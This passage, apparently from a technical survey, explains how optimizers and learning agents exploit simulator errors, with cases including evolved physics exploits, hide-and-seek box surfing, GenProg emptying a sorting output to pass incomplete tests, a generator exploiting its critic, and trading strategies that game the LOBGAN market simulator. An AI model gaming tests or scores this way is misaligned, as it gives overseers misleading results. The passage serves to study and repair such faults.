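If a policy takes pollution past the threshold, its score depends on a death rate that no data support, and a rate set too low would give the planner an error to exploit. A modeler could check for this by combining the two kinds of search, trying different values for the effect of pollution and finding the best policy for each. At 30 seconds a run, a hundred values would take less than an hour. If the best policy barely changed, not knowing the true death rate would matter little when choosing a policy. Costa-Alves and colleagues did not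 vary the fitted constants.

### Faults from policy search

The policy search led Costa-Alves and colleagues to one diagnosis, that World3 lacks substitution. When copper or oil becomes scarce in the model, nobody switches to another material or source of energy. They say this is why the stock of nonrenewable resources fell under every optimized policy, fastest under those that favoured welfare and slowest under the one with the smallest footprint.

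World3 counts only nonrenewable resources such as ores and fossil fuels, so the stock can never rise, as American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* points out. A modeler could find this limitation without an optimizer. The historical data showed a related problem, since proved reserves grew over the period as discoveries outpaced extraction. Neither score rewarded saving resources, so the search was not aimed at halting the decline, but it did show that the limitation persists however the world divides its output.

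Unlike the 80% tax exploit, the missing substitution did not give any policy a high score. If anything, it makes growth look worse than it is. The researchers noticed this pessimistic error because they looked at what happened to resources under all the policies, as well as the winning scores.

It is debatable whether this is an error. Costa-Alves and colleagues describe World3's structure as a source of both bias and knowledge, because overshoot and collapse follow from its feedback loops rather than from the tuning of its parameters. Whether this counts as a missing mechanism or as the central warning of *The Limits to Growth* depends on whether one believes that substitutes will arrive in time. Neither the optimizer nor a better fit to historical data can settle that question.

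All the optimized policies, even the one that maximizes welfare, put less into industry than business as usual does. Costa-Alves and colleagues do not present this as a fault, but it deserves suspicion. In World3, industry never becomes more productive and always depletes a stock that nothing can replace. Both assumptions could make industrial investment look worse than it is, which may be why the optimized policies reduce it.

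The policy with the smallest footprint reinvests almost nothing in industry. As the economy shrinks, the food supply falls and people die younger. In standard World3, a food shortage makes society shift capital into farming. The researchers removed that response when they gave the decision to the optimizer, so the simulated society no longer reacts to hunger on its own. If real people would force a change of course, the policy's low footprint comes at least partly from exploiting the missing response.

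Costa-Alves and colleagues suggest several structural repairs. They would replace the pollution sector with a small climate model, add metal recycling, or treat energy from renewable and nonrenewable sources as the economy's main input. They also consider refitting the entries in World3's 53 tables, but warn that there is too little reliable data to do this without overfitting. They made none of these changes and ran no optimizer against a repaired model, so their study completes the search and diagnosis but does not test whether the loop converges.

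## Physics simulators and the bugs that learning agents expose or hide

A physics simulator is easier to judge than World3, because the laws of mechanics determine how a falling block or a swinging arm should move. If a simulated creature gains energy from nowhere, the simulator is wrong. Nobody can yet settle whether omitting substitutes for copper and oil from World3 is an error. In the cases below, a learning agent takes the planner's role.

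### Exploits of simulated physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, the family of search methods that Miller used on World3. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of simulated blocks and scored them on how well they swam. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each one. The resulting errors were negligible for ordinary movements but built up for fast ones, so the creatures gained energy that their muscles had not supplied.

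A weight on a frictionless spring shows why twitching paid off. Its energy should stay constant, but Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. Suppose each step lasts a hundredth of a second. Over ten seconds, a weight with ω = 1 gains about 10% in energy, while one with ω = 10 ends up with about 21,000 times the energy it started with. Sims's creatures also found a collision bug that threw them into the air when they knocked two of their own corners together. After he patched such bugs, they evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

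Nick Cheney and his colleagues met a similar problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. In one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots vibrated and slid quickly across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground. They also changed how the simulator chose its time step, which made the error smaller, and raised the minimum body size, which only kept the search away from the error.

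*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes exploits by agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. Hiders built shelters out of movable boxes, and seekers used ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place far from their shelters. After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents could push themselves along even when off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them.

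Baker and colleagues do not report patching the bug that allowed box surfing. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. The bug remained, but a developer who watched only games where the hiders locked every box might never have seen it.

The researchers dealt with another exploit by changing the score. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. In the published version, agents lose ten points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square, while hiders lose one point for each time step they are seen. Changing the score was sensible because running away across an endless plain breaks no law of physics.

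### What software testers add

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers braked so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. Lehman and colleagues write that this experience led to ideas about using evolution to find software bugs, which later became part of search-based software engineering.

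Software testers would add a specification, a minimal reproduction and a regression test to the loop. The specification states what the program must do, regardless of what it does now. Feldt's solutions violate any reasonable specification, because nothing can stop an aircraft without exerting a force on it.

A specification can also show that a strange result is valid. Antoine Cully's team searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they thought was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which breaks no physical law.

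An optimizer can exploit an incomplete specification. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for other programs, once had to fix faulty sorting software. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the software return an empty list. The tests should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

A minimal reproduction is the smallest case that still shows the fault. It makes the cause much easier to find because little else is happening. The weight on a spring is enough to reproduce the bug behind the twitching swimmers, without any creature, water or evolution. For Feldt's bug, a single force calculation with a very large number would be enough.

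The tester then turns the reproduction into a regression test and runs it after every change to the program. For the spring, the test could require the energy to stay within 1% of its starting value for ten seconds. Such tests stop old bugs from returning unnoticed, but they don't show that the program is free of other bugs. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this. The next search violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

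### When counterexample-guided repair terminates

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether a loop of this kind must eventually stop, although their loop repairs neural networks instead of simulators. Its specification defines a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for them. A function *f* gives each output a score, which is negative exactly when the output breaks the specification. A counterexample is an input that produces such an output. The loop works as follows.

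1. Choose the network parameters with the lowest cost, such as prediction error, among those that give *f* ≥ 0 on every counterexample found so far.
2. Search the allowed inputs for the one where *f* is lowest.
3. If *f* is negative there, add that input to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The growing list of counterexamples serves as a set of regression tests that every new repair must pass. Only a verifier, a search method that always finds a counterexample when one exists, can establish that the repair is complete. A falsifier is usually faster but can miss some counterexamples.

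Boetius and colleagues proved that if the loop stops, the network meets the specification with the lowest loss, at least among similar parameter settings. They also proved that the loop does stop for linear models whose inputs lie in a bounded region with flat sides, because the worst violation is always at a corner and there are only finitely many corners to add to the list. A similar argument covers some single artificial neurons. For full neural networks with unbounded inputs, they constructed a case in which the counterexamples grow without bound and the loop never stops. They could not settle whether the loop always stops for neural networks with bounded inputs, which is the more practical case.

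The loop can run forever, even with a very simple model, if the search returns an arbitrary counterexample instead of the worst one. In their example, the model has one parameter, θ, and θ − *x* must not be negative for any *x* between 0 and 1. θ should also be as close to 0 as possible, so the right answer is 1. Starting from θ = 0, a search for the worst violation returns *x* = 1, and one repair sets θ to 1. A search that accepts any violation might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each of these is a real counterexample, and each repair removes it, but θ never gets past 1/2.

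This weakness seldom mattered in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for recognizing digits, controlling aircraft, detecting collisions and looking up database entries. Accepting any counterexample often took more rounds, but it was usually faster overall for the larger networks because finding the worst violation took so long.

The proofs do not cover a planner that searches for errors in simulated people. A falsifier returns only genuine violations, but the planner's highest-scoring policy may not be the one with the largest error, and it may even be a real discovery.

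*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) extended the method to agents that act over many steps. Here, a counterexample is a starting situation from which the agent reaches an unsafe state. Checking every small change to the agent would require many simulated runs, so they propose a safety critic, a learned model that predicts how close a run will come to danger. The agent may score well with an inaccurate critic without being safe, much as the planner's 80% tax did well only with the simulated taxpayers. The algorithm therefore corrects the critic on the known counterexamples, uses it to repair the agent, and repeats both steps until the counterexamples are gone.

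This process can undo its own repairs. After the first repair, the critic learns from the new agent's failures and may forget the old agent's. The agent can then return to its original behaviour, which the critic no longer recognizes as unsafe. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. If the full loop stops and a verifier finds no counterexample, the agent is safe, but the loop is not guaranteed to stop. The paper proposes the algorithm without testing it in experiments.

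### Errors that learning absorbs

A learning agent can also hide a bug by adapting to it. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. They had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor in a recent change to the simulator. The arm learned to swing its elbow away from the target and whip it back, which turned the whole robot. It still completed the task, so its success rate alone would not have revealed the fault. The researchers noticed because evolution was taking five times as long as before, and they looked at what the arm was doing.

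More recent experiments removed even that warning. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, trained agents on Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-link pendulum must swing itself up using a motor at its middle joint. The agent loses a point for every time step it takes. To speed up learning, the researchers added a bonus for bringing the pendulum's energy *E* closer to *E\**, its energy when upright. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the bonus was

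γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) = −|E(s) − E*|

and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. They calculated the energy from a separate model of the pendulum and made the second link in that model too heavy by various amounts. The table shows the average score during training over five runs, with higher scores meaning faster learning.

| Mass error in the bonus model | Target energy | Average score |
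|---|---|---|
| No bonus | none | −147.8 |
| 0% | 19.6 | −91.3 |
| 10% | 21.1 | −90.8 |
| 30% | 24.0 | −88.6 |
| 100% | 34.3 | −90.8 |
| 300% | 63.7 | −100.5 |

With the mass doubled, the bonus steered agents towards a badly wrong energy, but they learned as quickly as with the correct model. Learning slowed only when the mass was four times too large, and even then the bonus was better than none. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael conclude that a training run is a poor way to detect errors that agents can learn in spite of.

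This is strong evidence against waiting for agents to reveal errors, but the test was mild. The wrong mass affected only the bonus, and the agents practised on a correct Acrobot, so they could not score well by exploiting false physics. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form also leaves the best policies unchanged, so a wrong one can only speed up or slow down learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if agents trained entirely inside a simulator with the wrong mass, but it does show that training can look normal when the bonus comes from a badly wrong model. An engineer who later used the same model to design a motor for a real pendulum would carry the error into the design.

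### A detector that uses the laws of physics

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's own detector checks invariants, which are relationships that correct physics never violates, rather than relying on an agent's score. Acrobot's observations include the cosine and sine of each joint angle, and for each angle their squares must add up to one. With the motor off and no friction, the pendulum's total energy must stay constant. The detector measures how far a suspect simulator departs from each invariant, compares this with a trusted reference, and identifies any broken invariant.

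The program can then look for the cause. It takes products of up to three of Acrobot's six observed numbers and calculates how much each product changes between two moments. It finds the combination that changes least, which in a frictionless pendulum corresponds to the energy. It then compares that combination with the textbook energy formula, varying one physical constant at a time. If a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0 explains the result, the program reports that mass.

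The program also reports when no single constant explains the result. One test fault left out a Coriolis term, part of the force that rotating links exert on each other. Without that term, no choice of masses makes the energy constant, so changing the parameters cannot fix the simulator. The program helps a modeler decide whether to refit the parameters or repair the model's structure.

The researchers tested the detector on fifteen deliberate faults and two fault-free simulators. With noise-free data, it found all fifteen faults, identified the correct invariants and raised no false alarms. For all seven faults that involved an incorrect constant, it also identified that constant. With a little noise, it found twelve of the fifteen faults and identified only two of the seven constants.

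Simpler methods did nearly as well in some respects. Starting both simulators from identical conditions and comparing their outputs revealed all fifteen faults, even with noise, but did not show which law was broken. A standard statistical test, given the same measurements of each invariant, named the correct invariants for fourteen faults. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a list of physical laws to check, which amounts to a specification.

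In the version of Acrobot included in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments, the detector could not trace even a 30% error in a mass or length. That version takes steps of 0.2 seconds, and its numerical errors disturb the energy too much. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the detector could trace an error of 0.1%.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven environments and found no change in the physics. But they found that Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, returns joint angles and a fingertip position taken at slightly different moments. The mismatch is a few billionths, too small to affect any agent's score, and one extra function call removed it.

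The detector does not work for walking robots, because motors and contact with the ground keep adding and removing energy. It could not have found the bug that evolution accidentally discovered in Cheney's work, which let soft robots vibrate across the floor.

### What carries over to simulated people

Simulations of people also have some exact rules. The tax that people pay must equal the revenue the government collects, and nobody can work more than 24 hours a day. If a planner's policy breaks one of these rules, the modeler has found a coding error and can treat it like any other bug. But the rules constrain behaviour only loosely, and none of them fixes how much income people will report. In the tax example, the simulated accounts balanced at a rate of 80%, although real revenue was less than half the predicted amount.

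A modeler can still make a minimal reproduction by applying the disputed tax to one simulated taxpayer and recording the response. This shows which rule in the agent model produced the behaviour, but not whether real people would respond the same way.

Regression tests are also useful, but their expected answers have to come from measurements. The tax modeler could use both the older records and the failure at 80% as tests. No single elasticity fits them all, so counterexample-guided repair would fail at step 1 because it would find no acceptable parameter values.

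Unlike tests of physics, these tests can go out of date. A weight on a spring behaves the same way whatever the engineer expects, but taxpayers may change their behaviour if they find new tax shelters or expect a different policy next year (the Lucas critique). An accurate model of their new behaviour will then fail a test based on the old measurements, and the modeler has to decide whether to repair the model or drop the test.

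## A simulated stock market that trading strategies could exploit

Stock exchanges record every order they receive, so modelers know far more about how traders behave than about how taxpayers would react to an untried tax. But a firm testing a new strategy in a simulator needs to know how traders would react to its orders, and the records don't include reactions to orders that nobody placed. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) attacked one such simulator with simple trading strategies, worked out why the strategies made money, and retrained the simulated traders in three ways.

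### The limit order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. A limit order is either a bid, which is an offer to buy at a stated price or lower, or an ask, which is an offer to sell at a stated price or higher. A market order is an order to trade at the best price available. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, the midprice is the point halfway between them, and a tick is the smallest price step.

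Suppose the best bid is $98, and the asks are 20 shares at $100 and more than 20 at $101. A market order to buy 40 shares takes all 20 at $100 and another 20 at $101. The best ask is now $101, so the spread has widened from $2 to $3 and the midprice has risen from $99 to $99.50.

In a real market, other traders would notice the purchase and might change their own orders. Market replay, the usual way to test a strategy, leaves out this reaction. It submits the historical orders unchanged, even if the strategy has changed the order book.

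### One network for every trader

Public records do not show who placed which order, which makes it hard to simulate each trader separately. In *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data*, Coletta, Moulin and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a single neural network to simulate all the traders together. This network, which the 2023 paper calls LOBGAN, is the simulator's agent model and generates the market one order at a time.

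1. The simulator summarizes the last 30 seconds in a short list of measures, such as the spread, recent price changes and the balance between buyers and sellers.
2. The network receives these measures together with some random noise.
3. It outputs the next order, which may be a limit order, a market order, or the cancellation or replacement of an earlier order.
4. The simulated exchange carries out the order and updates the book, and the cycle starts again.

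A strategy under test sends its own orders to the same exchange. The network doesn't receive these orders directly, but it can react to them because they change the measures in step 1.

LOBGAN is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator generates an order for a given market state. The discriminator compares that order with the one that really came next and learns to tell real orders from generated ones, while the generator learns to make its orders harder to distinguish from real ones.

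One of the network's inputs is the order-book imbalance, the share of waiting orders that are bids:

imbalance = V_bid / (V_bid + V_ask).

Here V_bid and V_ask are the numbers of shares in the bids and asks at the best few prices. LOBGAN used two versions of the imbalance, one counting only the best price on each side and the other counting the best five. If 300 shares are waiting on each side, the imbalance is 0.5. If somebody adds a bid for another 300, the imbalance rises to 0.67.

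The network outputs an order's price as a depth, the distance from the best existing offer on the same side, instead of a dollar amount. A sell order with a depth of one tick goes one tick above the best ask, and a buy order with the same depth goes one tick below the best bid. Using depths made training more stable because their distribution stays much the same as the stock's price changes.

### Realism in isolation and interactive realism

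Coletta and colleagues distinguish two standards for a simulator like this. Realism in isolation means its output has the statistical properties of a real market when no outside trader takes part. Interactive realism means it also responds realistically to an outside trader's orders. Market replay is perfectly realistic in isolation because its output is the historical record, but it cannot respond to new orders.

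Developers had mostly chosen between versions of LOBGAN by judging their realism in isolation. After each round of training, they generated several days of trading and compared the prices, volumes and spreads with real ones by eye.

In the first interactive test, an agent bought steadily with market orders for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of all trading. The price rose quickly at first and then more slowly. When the buying stopped, the price fell until about two-thirds of its peak rise remained, much as studies of real markets have found. A second agent kept a limit order to buy 750 shares at the best bid. This moved the price more than the market orders had, which the researchers did not expect.

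To find the cause, they fixed one input at a time at an unusually low or high value, regardless of the actual state of the order book. They ran 60 simulations of 20 minutes for each setting. When the network received a high imbalance, it sent more market orders to buy and the price drifted upwards. A low imbalance had the opposite effect. Imbalance predicts price changes in real markets too, but LOBGAN relied on it too heavily.

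The historical records contain many moments when bids outnumbered asks because many people wanted to buy. One trader can produce the same imbalance with a single large order, and LOBGAN cannot distinguish the two cases, so the Lucas critique applies here too.

### Three attacks by hand

Coletta and colleagues then looked for strategies that made unrealistic profits. Each strategy started with no shares and sold any it still held at the end, so its final profit was in cash.

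The simplest strategy was a naive market maker. Market makers offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices when both offers are filled. Their main risk is that one side fills faster than the other, which leaves them holding shares when the price falls or owing shares when it rises. A careful market maker shifts its offers to reduce this risk, but the naive one kept equal orders at a fixed distance on each side and renewed them every five seconds. It profited consistently over a range of distances, but lost its advantage when it placed its orders right at the best prices, because they filled so often that it could accumulate a large holding that was expensive to sell off.

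The next strategy exploited the network's reliance on imbalance. It kept a bid for 200 shares one tick below the best bid and an ask for 20 shares one tick above the best ask. The large bid raised the imbalance, so LOBGAN pushed up the price while the strategy was buying. After ten minutes the strategy sold everything with a market order, which lowered the price, but not enough to erase the strategy's gain. Without the small ask, the strategy bought too many shares and the price rose too fast for other bids to fill in below it, so selling at the end cost more.

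A similar strategy raised the price with market orders instead of bids. LOBGAN reacted strongly to those as well, but the cost of selling the shares at the end cancelled the gains.

The last attack exploited the rule for pricing generated orders. If the best ask is $101, a generated sell order with a depth of $1 goes in at $102. If the attacker offers to sell a small amount at $99, that becomes the best ask, and the same generated order goes in at $100. As long as the attacker keeps a low offer in the book, all new generated asks follow it down. The attacker also keeps a larger order to sell 300 shares at a fixed distance above the best ask. It sells shares it does not own and profits by buying them back after the price falls. The attack worked consistently across a range of distances.

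### An attacker that learned for itself

Coletta and colleagues also trained a small reinforcement learner to trade in LOBGAN. It observed only the spread and its own holding, and chose among 15 ways of placing orders. Its policy combined the first two attacks. When the spread was wide, it behaved like the naive market maker. When it held many shares, it placed a large bid near the best price and an ask further away, which tended to push the price up. When it owed shares, it placed a large ask to push the price down.

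The researchers did not program these attacks into the learner, but they made the imbalance attack easy to find. They took nine of the learner's actions from an earlier study of market making and added six that placed a large order on only one side. The learner could not have found the pricing attack, because all its actions placed orders at least one tick behind the best price, so its failure to do so is not evidence of whether a less restricted learner would find it.

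### Deciding that the profits were unrealistic

The researchers judged the profits unrealistic from their knowledge of the business, without trying the strategies in a real market or comparing the profits with those of real traders. Market making is profitable in reality, but they considered it implausible that anyone could make steady money from a strategy that never adjusts to its own holdings. They also argued that a simulator should be too hard rather than too easy, because strategies almost never do better in live trading than in testing.

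The evidence is stronger for some attacks than for others. In the pricing attack, the researchers could trace the profit to a specific rule in the simulator that makes every new ask follow the attacker's. The imbalance attack exaggerates something that real traders do. Regulators even forbid spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders without intending to trade. Coletta and colleagues say that their strategies are not spoofing, because the orders stood a good chance of finding a counterparty and often did. However, the researchers had no measurement of how strongly real traders would have reacted.

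Coletta and colleagues suggest that a trading firm with records of its own market-making and other trading programs should run the same programs in the simulator, then adjust the simulator until the simulated profits match the recorded ones. They add that academic researchers will almost never have such records.

Financial theory provides another standard. A market model allows dynamic arbitrage if a trader can start and finish with no shares and still expect to make money purely by moving the price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, write the condition as

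v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T = 0 and E[X_T] > 0,

where vₜ is the number of shares bought at step t, with a minus sign for shares sold, and X_T is the final amount of cash.

Such profits are possible when large orders move the price less per share than small ones. In an extreme case, every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader buys ten shares one at a time, at 1 to 10 cents above the starting price, and then sells all ten in a single order at 9 cents above it. The profit is 35 cents before other costs.

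Tsaknaki and colleagues built a less extreme market of this kind and trained a reinforcement learner in it. The learner found profitable round trips without prior information about how the market worked. When prices were moderately volatile, it did better than a conventional method that was given the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from noisy data. The conventional method did better when volatility was low, and neither found profitable round trips when volatility was high.

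This standard suits the imbalance and pricing attacks, which profit by moving the price. It does not settle how to judge the market maker, who earns the spread in return for taking a risk. It also does not prove that a simulator is wrong. Tsaknaki and colleagues are concerned that learning programs could discover the same kind of manipulation in real markets. If so, the profitable strategy would reveal a weakness in real markets rather than an error in the simulator.

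### Three repairs

Coletta and colleagues retrained LOBGAN with different inputs and replayed the imbalance attack and the naive market maker on each new version. The original is v0.

| Version | Change | Imbalance attack | Naive market maker | Realism in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | None | Profit | Profit | Close to real data |
| v1 | More inputs | About breaks even | Loss | Similar, with slightly better prices |
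| v2 | v1 without imbalance at the best price | No control over the price | Slight loss, highly variable | Prices move more than 20% from the open |
| v3 | v1 with a randomized imbalance | Substantial loss, highly variable | Substantial loss, highly variable | Prices move around 10% from the open |

For v1 they added measures that covered more of the book and longer periods, such as the imbalance over the best ten prices, the balance of trades over ten minutes and the total volume traded. They also replaced price changes over a given number of events with changes over one and five minutes. With more measures to use, the network depended less on any single one, so a strategy that distorted one measure had less influence on the price.

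The v2 network no longer received the imbalance at the best price, the input that had made LOBGAN easy to exploit. The attack could no longer control the market, but that input had also helped keep prices realistic. Without it, waiting orders piled up over the day, the spread became more erratic, and prices followed strong trends.

In v3 they replaced all the fixed measures of imbalance with one that counted orders at the best one to five prices, with the number of prices chosen at random each time. An attacker could no longer be sure which orders the network would use. Volumes and spreads looked more realistic than in v2, though prices still drifted too far.

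Coletta and colleagues conclude that the new models are better in both realism and robustness. This is true of v1, but v3 is compared mainly with v2 and generates less realistic prices than v1. Those unrealistic prices may even partly explain v3's greater robustness. A market maker that never adjusts to its holdings is likely to lose money whenever prices follow strong trends, so part of the loss could come from the trends rather than from a more realistic reaction to the strategy.

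The researchers changed the network's inputs and retrained it on historical orders. Refitting the original network would not have been enough, because no parameter values would have let it respond to the last ten minutes of trading. The researchers did not write a missing behaviour into the model, as the tax modeler did with sheltering, so the repairs required little knowledge of how traders think. But the retraining gave the network no examples of how real traders respond to these attacks.

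### What the repairs left open

All three versions kept the original rule for pricing orders, so new orders still follow the best quote. The pricing attack would therefore probably still work, though Coletta and colleagues did not test it on these versions. They suggest pricing orders from a reference that a single stray order cannot shift so easily, but they had not yet found one.

They also trained no new attacker against v1, v2 or v3, in the main experiments or the appendix. The reinforcement learner traded only with the original. The results therefore show only that two known strategies stopped working. Researchers have since trained new attackers against repaired Go programs. If somebody tried this on v2 or v3 and found no exploit, that might not mean there was none, because Tsaknaki and colleagues found that high volatility can hide a real opportunity.

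Preferring a hard simulator also means accepting pessimistic errors, which a planner would not reveal. These errors may be acceptable to a bank that wants to avoid losses. They are less acceptable to someone who wants to know which of two strategies is better, because they may affect one more than the other.

Testing strategies in several simulators is a partial safeguard. Coletta and colleagues recommend training versions of LOBGAN on different sets of inputs, running each strategy in all of them, and perhaps judging it by its worst result. A strategy that depends on a weakness in one version would then also have to work in the others. The pricing attack might work in all of them, because every version described so far uses the same rule.

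### Putting the attacker inside training

LOBGAN trained on markets made up of real orders and its own earlier output, with no outside trader. Coletta and colleagues consider this one cause of its weaknesses, because a trader can create situations that the network did not encounter in training. They propose training attackers alongside the simulator so that it learns to resist them as they appear. Dann and colleagues later developed a related idea as a game between a simulator and policies that seek out its errors.

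Coletta and colleagues foresee a difficulty, because the network would then have to keep the attackers' profits low and also remain realistic in isolation. These aims can conflict. A network could defeat every attacker by moving the price sharply against each order it received, but no real market behaves like that. Real traders sometimes make money, so the right target for an attacker's profit is not zero, and the researchers had no data from which to set it. A term for realism would keep the generated market plausible when nobody else was trading, but the results for v2 and v3 suggest that it would not be easy to do better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

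### Market simulators since 2023

LOBGAN is no longer a leading simulator. Most newer ones learn to predict the next piece of the stream of messages sent to an exchange, much as a language model predicts text. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) compared several generators on the stocks of Alphabet and Intel, and models of this type outperformed the 2022 network. The benchmark mainly measures how realistic a simulator is when it runs on its own. It also checks how prices move after single events, such as a cancellation, but it does not add a trader who places a long series of orders.

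The models have also grown. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a J.P. Morgan model with 524 million parameters, trained on more than 9,000 American stocks, and proposes it as an environment for training trading agents. The main evidence that the model is realistic is that its prices share well-known properties of real ones, such as frequent extreme movements and clusters of volatile periods. LOBGAN also looked realistic by such standards before anyone attacked it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading programs, lists exploiting simulator faults as a key risk.

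One common fault is that the simulated market forgets what a trader has done to it. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, started from a simple model in which the next order depended only on the current imbalance and spread. They added a running record of recent trading:

φₜ = Σ G(t − tₖ) εₖ √Vₖ.

For each past trade k, εₖ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale, Vₖ is the trade's size, and G is a weight that shrinks as the trade gets older. After heavy buying, φ is positive and the simulator makes sales more likely, which pulls the price back down.

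Noble and colleagues then tested a strategy that traded on a price forecast, with a limit on how many shares it could hold. Without the record of past trades, a higher limit always brought more profit, so a planner would have chosen the highest one available. Adding the record, which is a structural repair, made profits level off or fall beyond a certain point. The researchers could see that the best limit had changed because they retested the whole range after the repair. However, they set the strength of the record's effect to match a theoretical curve, so a firm would need its own trading records to check whether the remaining profits were accurate.

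Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, measured the interactive realism of five recent neural generators on five stocks. In real markets, the effect of a large order on the price roughly follows a square-root law,

I(Q) = σ · Y · (Q/V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5,

where Q is the size of the order, V the day's trading volume, σ the daily volatility and Y a constant of about 0.5. An order four times as large therefore moves the price about twice as far. If β were 1, it would move the price four times as far.

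The researchers inserted 100 market orders of typical size into each generated market, spaced so that they made up a tenth of all market orders. They repeated each run with the orders hidden from the network, to separate its reaction from the mechanical effect of removing shares from the book. In all 25 combinations of generator and stock, the peak effect was at least three times as large when the orders were visible to the network. The generators had learned to react to other traders, although they were trained only to predict messages.

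In the generated markets, the exponent β ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so large orders moved the price too much compared with small ones. On the stock of the chipmaker AMD, the constant Y was also 4 to 17 times too large. The price also did not convincingly recover after a burst of orders ended. In real markets, about half the effect has disappeared after ten times the order's duration. In the generated markets, the price usually stayed where it was or kept moving in the same direction, and the few large falls occurred in markets that already drifted strongly without added orders.

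An agent trained in such a market could learn strategies that would do poorly in a real one. A real buyer can often save money by pausing to let the price recover, but pausing gains nothing if the price never recovers. Nigmatulin and colleagues warn that these simulators "can reward schedules that a real book would punish". They did not train an agent to find out how much it could gain from such schedules.

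Their results also show that a generator's match to real data is a poor guide to how it reacts to added orders. Three of the generators had similar scores for matching real data but reacted quite differently to the orders. On Microsoft's stock, the generators that matched the data better tended to be further from the square-root law, though with only five generators this could be chance.

In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) took a generator already trained to predict messages for Alphabet's stock and trained it further against a critic, a network trained to distinguish generated sequences from real ones. Unlike the adversary that Coletta and colleagues proposed, the critic does no trading and only judges whether the market looks real. Over ten training runs, the further training reduced the average error on the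 LOB-Bench measures by 17.6%, on data from months outside the generator's training data.

The improvement did not last if training went on too long. In three longer trial runs, the generator became more realistic for about 15 to 20 steps, then began to exploit the critic, getting better scores while its output got worse. By step 50, one run had a larger error than before the extra training, and the other two had roughly the same error as before it. Bismuth and colleagues therefore decided when to stop training using a separate benchmark that did not depend on the critic's scores.

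Even the best versions had become less accurate in areas the critic did not cover. Its input was the stream of messages, not the order book, and the error in the spread grew by 34%. Bismuth and colleagues suggest giving the critic other targets, and they consider a realistic response to a trader's orders the most important. That would bring the method closer to the 2023 proposal, but it would still require measurements of how real markets respond.

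## Economic planners whose simulated people were checked against real ones

Coletta and colleagues could not measure how real traders would have reacted to their attacks. Researchers who study small economic games can measure real reactions by paying people to take the simulated players' places. Two groups have done this with planners that set taxes or share out money, but they built their simulated people differently. Zheng and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, gave the simulated earners in the AI Economist a goal and let them learn to pursue it under any tax. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained virtual players to copy what people had done in recorded games, without giving them a goal.

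### Earners that relearn their behaviour

In their first AI Economist paper (2020), Zheng and colleagues argue that training a planner on earners who never change their behaviour is of little use, because the planner's score would not reflect how earners respond to its taxes. They therefore trained the planner and the earners at the same time.

This two-level training is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is learning to solve. An earner that faces a random 90% tax early in training may learn that building houses never pays, and stop building them. The earners therefore trained first without taxes. When the planner joined them, the cap on its tax rates rose gradually from 10% to 100%. In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues also exposed the earners to a wide range of random taxes before the planner began to optimize. This should keep the planner from getting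 a high score by changing taxes faster than the earners can learn to react.

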